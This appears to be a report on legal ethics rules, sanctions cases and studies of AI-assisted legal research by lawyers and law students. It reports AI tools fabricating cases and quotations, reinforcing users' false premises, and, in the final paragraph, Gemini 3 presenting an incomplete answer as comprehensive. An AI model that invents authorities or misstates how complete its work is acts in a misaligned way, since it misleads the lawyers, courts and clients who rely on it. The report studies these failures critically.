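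If her search never finds the decision, she has not broken this rule, but she may have broken Rule 1.1, on competence, which requires "thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". Neither rule sets a minimum level of recall. Under the official comments to Rule 1.1, the preparation needed depends partly on what is at stake, so a single query might be enough for a minor point but not for one that decides the case. California's version of the rule covers only failures that are intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. A client who lost because of a missed case could still sue for malpractice.

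The outcome is less clear when the tool ranks the adverse case 14th and the lawyer stops reading after the 10th result. The Model Rules define knowledge as actual knowledge, but a tribunal may infer it from the circumstances. The lawyer in this example probably didn't know about the case but might have trouble proving it.

Rule 3.3 also forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court, and requires her to correct any material false statement she has already made. If she discovers after filing that a cited case does not support an important point, she has to tell the court even if her opponent hasn't noticed.

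### Knowing what the tool searched

In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the ABA's ethics committee applied the existing rules to generative AI. Lawyers need not become experts, but they must reasonably understand what the tool they use can and can't do. How much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarises. The committee was stricter about court filings, where lawyers must review the analysis and the citations and correct any errors. Those errors include leaving out controlling authority, so checking only the cases in the answer is not enough.

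A California lawsuit shows how a lawyer can misunderstand an AI tool. LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports the admission, and Brinsa's blog article *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes the filings in more detail. Seven nonexistent cases appeared across eight documents, along with wrong case names and quotations that were not in the cited decisions. The lawyer who had used the AI said she believed, mistakenly, that the platform, Irys, was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally.

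Irys's current documentation describes a case search that uses CourtListener and a separate citation-checking feature, but as Brinsa points out, this doesn't establish which version or settings she had. The documentation does show why "legal AI" is too vague a description to rely on, since a product may search case law in one mode and write from the model's training in another, and the two answers can look alike. Before using a tool on a client's matter, a lawyer should find out which collection it searches, whether the search is switched on, and what its citation check covers. The lawyer should also open a few of the cited opinions from inside the tool, because a tool that can't display an opinion may never have retrieved it.

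The size of a sanction is a poor guide to how bad the research was. A judge ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs for three filings with fictitious citations and holdings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

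Supervisors are also responsible. Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the nonlawyers who help them, including outside services, act compatibly with the lawyers' own duties. Rule 5.1 requires the same of lawyers who supervise junior lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are mostly law students, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. A partner who receives a memo from a summer associate should assume that AI helped produce it and ask which cases the associate has read. In the State Farm case, the lead trial lawyer had to apologise to the court for research that his co-counsel had done.

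### Real cases with invented contents

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cited cases existed, but the quotations were not in them, and many of the cases did not discuss the topic. The lawyer had written his own drafts, asked ChatGPT to improve the writing, and checked the result for errors with other AI tools. He did not read the final version before filing it. The court fined him $10,000 and held that lawyers must personally read and verify every authority they cite.

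The errors in *Noland* seem to have entered during editing, after the research was over. A lawyer who has checked every case can still file false quotations if a language model then revises the draft, so the final citation check has to come after the last AI edit.

The other side's lawyers had also missed the fabrications, and the court refused to award them costs partly because they had not reported the false citations. Even a lawyer who never uses AI therefore has reason to check an opponent's authorities.

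Dickerson (2026), in *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing*, reports that justices on West Virginia's highest court questioned a lawyer in 2026 about misquotations and "fabricated" syllabus points. Syllabus points are that court's own numbered statements of the law it has decided, so inventing one amounts to inventing a holding.

### England and Wales after *Ayinde*

The leading English decision, from June 2025, dealt with two cases together. In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a homelessness claim against the London borough of Haringey. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 authorities cited in that case, 18 did not exist, and many of the real ones did not support the points made.

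The High Court held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. It gave the National Archives' case law database, the official law reports and reputable publishers' databases as examples. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, so the solicitor who relied on his client's research could not blame the client. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers comply. Its sanctions range from a public reprimand to proceedings for contempt of court and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Wiggin's *AI and Court Documents* quotes the President of the King's Bench Division as warning that AI use needs "an appropriate degree of oversight".

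English barristers also have a wider duty than American lawyers to disclose authority. They must take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions before the court, whether or not they know of them, so a barrister can breach this duty by searching badly. The rule for solicitors is closer to the American one because it covers cases they know of that are likely to affect the outcome.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had trouble with nonexistent cases twice in 2026. In July it admitted that AI had produced false authorities in an extradition appeal. According to Legal Futures, the CPS had cited two of them in its grounds of opposition, and junior counsel then repeated them in a later document. Nobody noticed them while the court was deciding whether to let the appeal proceed. False citations could spread the same way in a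 firm that runs RAG over its old briefs, because one unchecked brief in the index could supply a fictitious case to later answers on the same subject, with a working link to the brief as its source.

The second case concerned a prosecutor's written record of a decision to continue prosecuting a child. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the record referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly decided in 2024. The prosecutor later said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the legal propositions she had attributed to *R v J*.

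The judges called this "unsatisfactory" but rejected the challenge because they found that none of the disputed principles in the record was wrong in law. They did not explain where *R v J* had come from, so their decision is not evidence about any AI tool. It does show that a real case cited in place of a fictitious one must support the proposition.

### Rules changed and proposed in 2026

On 8 January 2026, Colorado became the first American jurisdiction to adopt AI-specific changes to its professional rules, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). The amended rules say lawyers may be accountable for violations that result from technology they use "directly or indirectly". A new comment lists rules that AI use can affect, including those on fees, confidentiality and bias. The article, co-written by the chair of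 the subcommittee that drafted the changes, calls them modest and neutral. They mostly restate existing duties, though the word "indirectly" should make it harder for a lawyer to disclaim an error in a colleague's AI-assisted memo.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to Rule 3.3 requiring lawyers to verify that no cited authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". This covers misgrounded answers as well as invented cases. A similar comment on Rule 1.1 would require lawyers to verify authorities they cite to clients and other parties, even in advice that never reaches a court. The second public consultation on the proposals closed on 6 August 2026.

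In February, the American Bar Association's House of Delegates also began requiring properly checked citations in the resolutions and reports it debates, according to the association's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026).

In *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, consulted until 14 April on whether lawyers in England and Wales need new rules. It proposed requiring declarations of AI use essentially where AI has generated evidence, according to Whittaker's *Court documents and AI*. Stephenson Harwood reports that the working group thought lawyers' existing duties might be enough for written arguments. Weightmans, in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*, expected the final report later in 2026. Treating evidence and written arguments differently seems right for legal research. A judge could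 not learn from a declaration of AI use whether the lawyer had read the cases, and if declarations were required, almost every lawyer might soon have to make one.

### What the count of false citations leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material. By November 2026 it had more than 2,000 decisions from around the world, according to Hicks. Most involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers.

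The database shows that false citations have continued to appear in court filings since 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. It can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while the share containing a false citation fell by half, the number containing one would still rise by 50%.

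The count also combines general chatbots with legal research products, and lawyers often don't disclose which tool they used, so it can't show whether RAG reduces fabrication or which vendor's product is safest. A decision enters the database only if someone notices the error and a court mentions it. The database probably understates misgrounding more than fabrication, because misgrounding is harder to notice. It also doesn't record relevant cases that a search missed, because they leave no false citation.

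A British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee has similar limits. It reached 100 entries in October 2026, of which 64% involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers or law firms. Lee warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that the entries include suspected and disputed errors and that the percentages do not show how often each group makes mistakes. Litigants without lawyers may appear more often because more of them use general chatbots, because they check less, or because many entries come from tribunals where people often represent themselves.

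### What free tools can check

Free Law Project's Citation Lookup takes a citation and opens the matching case on CourtListener. If a user pastes in a whole passage, it looks up only the first citation. A separate service for developers checks every citation in a document against a database of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find. Free Law Project also offers a connector that lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener, which should make them less likely to invent citations.

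When a citation matches a real case, the lawyer still has to compare the names, because a made-up case name may come with a different case's volume and page number. A case that produces no match may still be real, since it may be missing from the collection or the citation may have a typing error. She should look for it in another database before accusing an opponent of inventing it.

These tools test only whether a case exists, as Hicks acknowledges, so the lawyer still has to read the case and run it through a citator. Free Law Project's open citator was still unfinished in November 2026, though more than 80 volunteer legal experts had helped to label its test examples. Lawyers can look up English cases for free in the National Archives' database and on BAILII, though both have limited coverage.

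### Confidentiality and barriers between matters

Rule 1.6 protects all information relating to a client's representation, including facts that are not secret. A search query can reveal much of this information. The Sacramento lawyer doesn't need to include her client's name, address or son's illness to search for cases about mould. The official comments also allow a lawyer to discuss a matter as a hypothetical if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the client, but a detailed account of an unusual dispute could identify the client even without names.

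The ABA committee was most concerned in Opinion 512 about tools that learn from what users enter. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Under California's proposed comment on Rule 1.6, the test would instead be whether there is a substantial risk of misuse, considering whether the provider keeps the data or trains on it, its security, and who else could gain access. Under either approach, the lawyer has to read the contract, because a promise not to train on the data does not necessarily mean that the provider deletes it.

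A client's chatbot conversations about a dispute may also have to be disclosed. Colorado Lawyer cites *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which a federal court in New York held that legal privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with a publicly available AI tool about a criminal investigation. The ruling did not concern a lawyer using a firm's own system, and other courts may disagree, but lawyers should still warn clients early about the risk of disclosure.

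The duty of confidentiality still applies when a firm keeps its search system in-house. Opinion 512 warns that a tool that learns from one client's information may reveal it to lawyers at the same firm who work for another client. Under the Model Rules, screening a lawyer from a matter means isolating the lawyer from any participation in it, which normally includes blocking access to the files. English solicitors who hold one client's confidential information while acting for another with an adverse interest need the first client's informed consent or measures that leave "no real risk" of disclosure.

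The access controls described earlier therefore have to cover everything derived from the files, including saved answers, summaries, query logs and embeddings. Researchers have reconstructed short texts almost word for word from embeddings. A log entry reading "can our client withdraw from the merger before Friday" is as sensitive as a memo on the subject. Some clients' terms may also forbid using their documents for other clients' work, in which case the firm should exclude those clients' matters from the shared index.

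### A research record that another lawyer can audit

The Model Rules do not require a written record of research. Without one, a lawyer who has to explain an error to a judge months later will depend on memory, and the prosecutor's witness statement about *R v J* shows how unconvincing that can be. A record made at the time also lets a supervisor test part of the work without repeating all of it.

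For the Sacramento dispute, one entry might look like this. The results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a California tenant who complained only by text still owe rent after moving out? |
| Tool | Product name, version and mode; model version if shown; case search switched on |
| Collection | California appellate decisions; coverage dates checked on the vendor's page |
| Query | "tenant liable for rent after moving out without written notice to landlord" |
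| Filters | Published decisions only; no date limit |
| Run | 4 December 2026, by the associate; full list of results and AI answer saved |
| Reviewed | First 30 of 112 results by summary; 6 opinions read in full |
| Kept | *Green*, for the warranty; the appellate decision on written notice, as adverse |
| Rejected | Two cases on commercial leases; one in which the tenant had caused the damage; one reversed on appeal |
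| Citator | All kept cases checked on 4 December; repeat on the day of filing |
| Not done | No search of unpublished decisions or federal courts |

The lawyer needs to save the AI answer along with the list of results, because a language model may answer the same question differently the next day. If an agent planned the search, the record should include the lawyer's first instruction and every query the agent ran.

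Reasons for rejecting cases are tedious to write, but they are the most useful part for an auditor. A supervisor could open two of the rejected cases and check the associate's reasons. She could verify "the tenant caused the damage" in a few minutes, but she couldn't tell from "the facts differ" whether the difference matters.

The record should distinguish cases the associate read from cases that appeared only in a list. This protects both lawyers if someone later questions what they knew, and it shows the supervisor where an adverse case might have been missed. The record will also reveal the client's problem and the weak points in the argument, so it should be kept in the matter's file under the same access restrictions as the rest.

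## How AI-assisted research compares with manual research, and what it does to legal reasoning

A research record shows how a lawyer searched, but not whether she would have done better without the AI tool. Testing that requires grading answers to the same questions, researched with and without AI. The evaluation company Vals AI compared lawyers with four AI products this way in 2025, and law professors have run randomised trials in which only some students had AI. The AI side generally did better, although in the earliest trial the gain was mostly in speed. None of these studies counted the relevant cases that each side missed.

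### Lawyers against four AI products

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with lawyers on questions about American law. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith wrote the questions, each with a reference answer and the sources a good answer should cite. The lawyers who answered them came from one American firm and could use any research tool that did not use generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

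| Criterion | Weight | What earned full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | Correct in substance, with only minor omissions |
| Authoritativeness | 40% | Cites the sources in the reference answer, with only minor errors of form |
| Appropriateness | 10% | Clear, free of errors and ready to share with a client |

The three legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, and ChatGPT also scored 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to the legal technology blog LawSites. For authoritativeness, the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. All four products beat the lawyers on this criterion too, so the lawyers must have scored below 70%. The weighted totals were 74% to 78% for the products and 69% for the lawyers.

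Accounts of the study disagree on basic facts. LawSites says there were 210 questions, but the report describes 200, one of which Vals AI discarded because it named the wrong jurisdiction, leaving 199. LawSites gives the ChatGPT version as GPT-4, while the report identifies the product as ChatGPT Team, with web search on by default, and gives no model version. LawSites also reports that scores dropped 11 points on questions about several jurisdictions. The report puts the drop at 14 points, as does LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

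Only 14 questions covered more than one jurisdiction, so the size of the drop is uncertain. ChatGPT's scores did not fall. On one question that required a survey of all 50 states, Counsel Stack timed out and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. The lawyers and ChatGPT got the substance right but cited only a few public sources.

Some of the report's other figures don't fit together. Vals AI says that the products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. Across 199 questions, that would put the products about 21 points ahead:

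> (150 × 31 − 49 × 9) / 199 ≈ 21

They are only 5 to 9 points ahead in the totals. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, for example by using the best product on each question. The totals are safer to quote.

### How fair the comparison was

The lawyers had two weeks and spent an average of about 23 minutes on each question, according to LawSites. At that rate, 199 questions take 77 hours. The products took seconds or minutes. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* notes that the lawyers seem to have had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send back weak answers. Lawyers working on a real matter would usually have both. The test also put the products at a disadvantage by giving them each question as a single prompt with no follow-up.

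The scoring favoured long answers. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. The lawyers cited the statute's definition and one court ruling, and scored 18%. The products scored 80% to 100% because they also explained the exceptions. A partner reading the lawyers' answer could have asked for the exceptions, but only if she suspected there were any.

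The lawyers did much better on a question about whether California law lets a buyer cancel a deal or claim triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". They recognised that "sponsor" and "broker" were terms from the securities business and scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered a question about real estate instead.

Every question also came with an instruction about which law to search, such as federal case law, so neither side had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied. A tool can easily get that step wrong.

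Authoritativeness was the study's closest measure of recall, since full marks required citing the sources in the reference answer. But the firms supplied only a minimum answer, so a response could miss an adverse decision that wasn't listed and still get full marks. The scoring guide also allowed two points out of three for citing a non-binding court or superseded law, though a lawyer who relied on superseded law in court would fare worse. The study is therefore good evidence that AI products could answer short research questions at least as well as these lawyers, but it shows almost nothing about whether either side's research was thorough.

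The largest vendors are missing from the results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew its Vincent product before publication, saying the benchmark did not suit enterprise tools. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, which could make the published scores look better than the market as a whole. It also says at least one of the vendors tested is its customer. *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes CoCounsel, Harvey and Legora as the big presences at a 2026 legal technology conference, and none of the three was in the test.

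Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, and newer models would probably do better. It seems not to have published a newer comparison with lawyers by early December 2026. Vals AI did test 23 models on civil legal problems with NextLadder Ventures, but that test measured how well the models could guide members of the public. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services and did better at explaining the law.

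### Law students with and without AI

Most lawyers who use AI work with it instead of handing over the question, so a trial of people using the tools is closer to practice than a test of the AI alone. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran an early trial of this kind, giving some law students GPT-4, a model from 2023 (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Those students worked much faster, but their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

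*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tool in October and early November 2024. One was Vincent AI, a RAG product that vLex then owned. The other was OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that worked through a problem before answering but did not search for law. Second- and third-year students completed six assignments, including an email to a client, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit). Each student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

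LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the results of the first version of the paper. The percentages compare using each tool with using no AI.

| Measure | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (four of six tasks) | 8% to 15% higher | 10% to 28% higher |
| Time (five of six tasks) | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
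| Productivity (five of six tasks) | 38% to 115% higher | 34% to 140% higher |
| Invented material | 3 instances | 11 instances |

According to the preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students who used Vincent invented about as much material as students without AI. This is encouraging for RAG, but the numbers are small. If each of the 14 instances had been equally likely to come from either tool, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time.

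Most of the gains in quality came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. There was little sign that either tool made the work more accurate, except when students with o1-preview analysed a single document the researchers supplied. Only o1-preview improved the analysis itself, in three of the six assignments. Neither tool improved the quality of work on the one transactional task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

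The productivity figures, calculated as quality score divided by minutes, are larger than the changes in quality and time would suggest. Even if Vincent's largest quality improvement and largest time saving came on the same task, dividing the averages would give a gain of 83% (1.15 / 0.63), not 115%. The researchers probably calculated each student's productivity before averaging, which gives fast workers more influence. For example, if two students both score 4, one in 20 minutes and the other in 60, their average productivity is 0.13 points per minute, but their average score divided by their average time is 0.10. The published article gives a combined range of 50% to 130% for the two tools. The time savings are more useful to a lawyer planning her week than either set of productivity figures.

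Sources also differ on how many students took part. Barry and colleagues (2024) planned for 153 in the trial's public registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*. The first version of the paper and Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of one of the two law schools involved, both report 127. Clio, which now owns Vincent, gives 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* and attributes it to the published article. The published abstract gives no number, so 127 is the better supported figure, though the researchers may have revised it along with the productivity results.

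The students reported their own times. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, about six weeks after it ended, so the registration doesn't show that they chose their measures before seeing the data. Both vendors provided free access to their tools, but neither funded the work.

### Whether early help weakens later reasoning

A student who uses Vincent may hand in a better memo but understand the law less well than one who read every case unaided. Nobody would notice the weaker understanding until a judge or partner asked a question the memo didn't answer. Four University of Minnesota professors, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, tested whether this happens in autumn 2025 and released the results in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*.

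About 100 second- and third-year students worked on a problem about servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that bind an object's later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks. It was written by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper.

| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating the rule, from five supplied sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
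| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The researchers told the early-AI group to upload the sources, ask Gemini for the rule, check its answer against the sources and ask follow-up questions. They expected these students to write better first memos but do worse after losing the tool because they would have engaged less with the material.

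The early-AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The group also wrote better second memos, when nobody had AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said this second result was "the exact opposite" of what the team had predicted. The advantage on the second memo disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of each student's first memo. Schwarcz concludes that Gemini helped students understand the rule, which then helped them apply it.

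Another possible explanation is that the early-AI group had a better document in front of them, since students could consult their first memos while writing the second. A good memo would help even a student who had understood little of it, and adjusting for the quality of the first memo can't separate the two explanations. The closed-book questions are a better test of what the students had learned. On comprehension, the paper concludes only that early AI use did not diminish it. That is useful evidence against the fear that brief AI use weakens a lawyer's understanding, but it doesn't show that the students became better lawyers.

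Another criticism, made in a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), is that the 75-minute limit on the first memo was too short for the control group to absorb the sources. A reply on the study's behalf says that the sources ran to 12 pages, that the researchers had tested the limit beforehand, and that the control group used 69.46 minutes on average. With an average so close to the limit, many students must have used nearly all their time, and some may well have done better with more. The result might not hold for a lawyer with a whole day to read 12 pages, though lawyers face deadlines too.

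On the final task, weak memos tended to improve after revision with Gemini, while strong ones tended to get worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made their wording less precise. The consequences were worse in *Noland*, where false quotations seem to have entered a brief when the lawyer used ChatGPT to improve the writing.

Luck in grading could explain part of this pattern. A memo that got a generous grade the first time tends to score lower the second time, even if its quality hasn't changed, and a harshly graded one tends to score higher. A group revising without AI would have shown how much of the change came from luck, but every student had Gemini for the last task.

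Schwarcz acknowledges that a different design might have produced the result the team had expected, and that the trial did not measure the effects of years of AI use. He bans AI for his own first-year students because he thinks they first need to learn how to judge its answers. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, he advises lawyers to use AI on narrow, well-defined parts of a project where they can assess the results, and to use it less when tired or short of time.

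### What thorough reasoning requires

Better grades don't necessarily mean more thorough reasoning. A lawyer reasons thoroughly about a question if she spots the issues the facts raise, states each rule with its exceptions, addresses the adverse cases, and tests each analogy by asking whether the differences between the earlier case and her client's would change the result.

For the Sacramento tenant, the issues include habitability, constructive eviction and notice. The warranty may have exceptions, such as damage the tenant caused. The (invented) appellate decision on written notice is the adverse case, and the analogy with *Green* has to hold even though the tenant in *Green* had not moved out. An answer could be accurate, well written and properly cited while dealing with only the first of these points.

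The Vals study and the two more recent trials measured these elements unevenly.

| Element | Vals AI, 2025 | Vincent and o1-preview trial, 2024 | Gemini trial, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues spotted | Hardly, since each question set the issue | Only as part of a general score for analysis | Partly, in the second memo |
| Rules with exceptions | Yes, when the reference answer included them | Not scored separately | Yes, in the first memo |
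| Adverse cases faced | No | Not scored separately | Students had to rebut counterarguments, but did not search for cases |
| Analogies tested | Rarely | Not scored separately | Partly, by applying the rule to new facts |

The evidence that AI helps is strongest for stating rules with their exceptions. AI products did this better than the lawyers on the question about nonprofits, and students with Gemini did it better than students without. There is almost no evidence about adverse cases. The Gemini trial is the most informative of the three about reasoning, but it involved no search. Schwarcz says the team chose a fixed set of sources because students using a research tool such as Westlaw would each have found different ones. That makes sense for an experiment about understanding, but the trial can't show how a poor search affects the reasoning that follows.

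### More time for analysis and more doctrines to consider

The first argument for AI-assisted research is that it saves time. Suppose the tenant's lawyer has two hours for the question. Working by hand, she might need 90 minutes to find the cases, which leaves 30 to think about them. If a tool finds the same cases in 20 minutes, she has 100 minutes to compare their facts with her client's and prepare for the landlord's best argument.

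The tool may also show her a doctrine she had never heard of, such as constructive eviction. If she missed it, thinking longer about the warranty of habitability would not make up for the omission. Unaided lawyers are also a weak baseline, since those in the STAIRS study missed most of the relevant documents without realising it.

In the 2024 trial, students with either tool finished five of the six assignments faster, which supports the claim about time. The trial doesn't show that they spent the saved time on analysis. They could finish early, and a lawyer with other work waiting may do the same. The better analysis came from o1-preview, which did no searching, rather than from the RAG tool, so better search may not by itself lead to deeper reasoning. Schwarcz and his co-authors expected larger gains from combining legal sources with a reasoning model than from either alone, and newer products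 do combine them.

Checking the tool's answer reduces the time saved. The hypothetical answer about the Sacramento tenant took 75 minutes to check, which would leave the lawyer 25 of the 100 minutes, slightly less than she had working by hand. This comparison slightly understates the tool's benefit, because reading *Green* to check a statement is also a way of analysing the case. But if she skips the reading to save time, she loses both the check and the analysis.

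Tests of search systems support the claim about unfamiliar doctrines, especially tests that use questions in ordinary language, but none of the studies of lawyers or students measured it. Researchers could easily test it by giving the tenant's story to two groups, one with AI and one without, and counting how many people in each discuss both doctrines.

### Settling on an answer too early

A lawyer researching manually usually sees the possible issues before she reaches an answer. A treatise chapter on a tenant's remedies will discuss several, and she has to decide which ones fit. A RAG tool gives her a conclusion first, with citations. If the tool has treated the problem as one about habitability, the citations will be about habitability, and so will her follow-up questions. Each reply makes the first answer look better supported, although she has never tested whether habitability is the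 right issue. Checking every citation won't test that either, because the cases may all support what the answer claims.

The question about unlicensed brokers shows how this could happen. A product that misread it as a real estate question could find genuine statutes on real estate brokers and describe them correctly. The lawyers in the Vals study avoided the mistake because they knew what "sponsor" meant in that business. A junior lawyer who didn't know might find the real estate answer convincing.

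Users can also decide the issue in advance by putting an assumption into the question. LLRX describes tests that Anna Guo ran in 2024 on products for in-house lawyers. Most of them reinforced the false premises in leading questions. The tests were about extracting information from documents and the products are now old, but asking "Which cases let my client stop paying rent?" can still lead a tool to leave out the cases that don't.

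Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in an essay that lawyers often struggle to understand AI answers deeply when the issues are complex or unfamiliar, which makes it harder to evaluate the answers, advise clients and bring separate issues together. They think the problem is worst for junior lawyers. The essay seems to conflict with the Gemini trial, which Schwarcz also co-wrote, because the two consider different situations. The students in the trial had five short sources, instructions to check them, and a partner's email telling them which rule to work out, so they had little opportunity to focus on the wrong issue. The trial suggests that an AI summary can help a lawyer who already has the right question, while the essay is about lawyers who are new to the whole subject.

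The order in which a lawyer works may matter more than how much she uses AI. Before opening the tool, the tenant's lawyer could spend ten minutes with a treatise and write down every legal theory that might apply. She can then ask about each theory separately, without saying which side she represents. Asking the tool which other doctrines might cover the same facts can also help her consider theories she missed. This approach resembles Schwarcz's advice to divide the work into small pieces, though no trial has yet tested whether it keeps lawyers from settling on a theory too early.

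### Citing the same few cases

If many lawyers get their cases from the same few tools, they may all start citing the same authorities. A product that passes ten passages to its language model can't cite more than ten cases from that search. Ten lawyers who ask it similar questions about habitability might cite a dozen different cases between them, whereas ten lawyers using different treatises, databases and old briefs might cite thirty. (The numbers are invented.)

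Manual research spread lawyers' attention across different cases partly by accident. Mart's comparison of six databases showed that lawyers who typed identical queries in different databases could see quite different cases.

The effect could also reinforce itself. If a ranking formula rewards frequently cited cases, each new citation moves a case higher in the next lawyer's results. Search that relies on how later judges describe a case also favors cited cases, because an uncited decision has no descriptions to match. A sound but obscure appellate ruling could drop out of use without any court rejecting it.

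Neither the Vals study nor the student trials measured this, so it remains a plausible risk without direct evidence. One reason for doubt is Professor Peoples's finding, quoted in a Jotwell review, that researchers who repeat an identical prompt will "never receive the same responses", although responses with different wording can still cite the same cases. Manual research also concentrated attention on certain cases, since everyone who opened the same treatise or looked up the same key number saw the same leading cases.

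Some concentration of citations is harmless or even helpful, since every brief on habitability in California should cite *Green*. It would do harm in unsettled areas, where a less familiar case might suggest a better rule or a useful distinction. Researchers could look for the effect by counting the different cases cited in briefs on one question before and after firms adopted AI. They would have to allow for new decisions, since a recent landmark ruling would concentrate citations even without AI.

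### What lawyers and librarians report

LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026) reports a LexisNexis UK survey in which 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms said they were completely dependent on AI for their work. LexisNexis sells AI research tools, so it has an interest in presenting them as indispensable. The answers also don't show whether those lawyers could no longer research well by hand or just wouldn't want to.

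BARBRI, a legal education company, found that firms were adopting AI faster than they could measure its effect on how their lawyers behave, according to LawFuel's *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes* (2026). BARBRI would gain if firms bought more training, but a firm could check the finding for itself by asking whether it has compared any lawyer's unaided work before and after it adopted AI.

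LLRX's review of the research, first published on AI Law Librarians, recommends legal products when citations and later treatment matter, because these products draw on databases with citators. It recommends general AI with web search for very recent or unusual sources. The Vals results support this advice, since ChatGPT beat the legal products on authoritativeness only for questions that needed the most up-to-date information.

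Individual side-by-side tests can reveal problems that surveys miss, although one person's test is weak evidence of how common those problems are. The consultant behind Midwest Frontier AI gave the same research task to Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT, and Gemini did worse. When he repeated the task with Gemini 3, it failed again and presented its incomplete answer as comprehensive.
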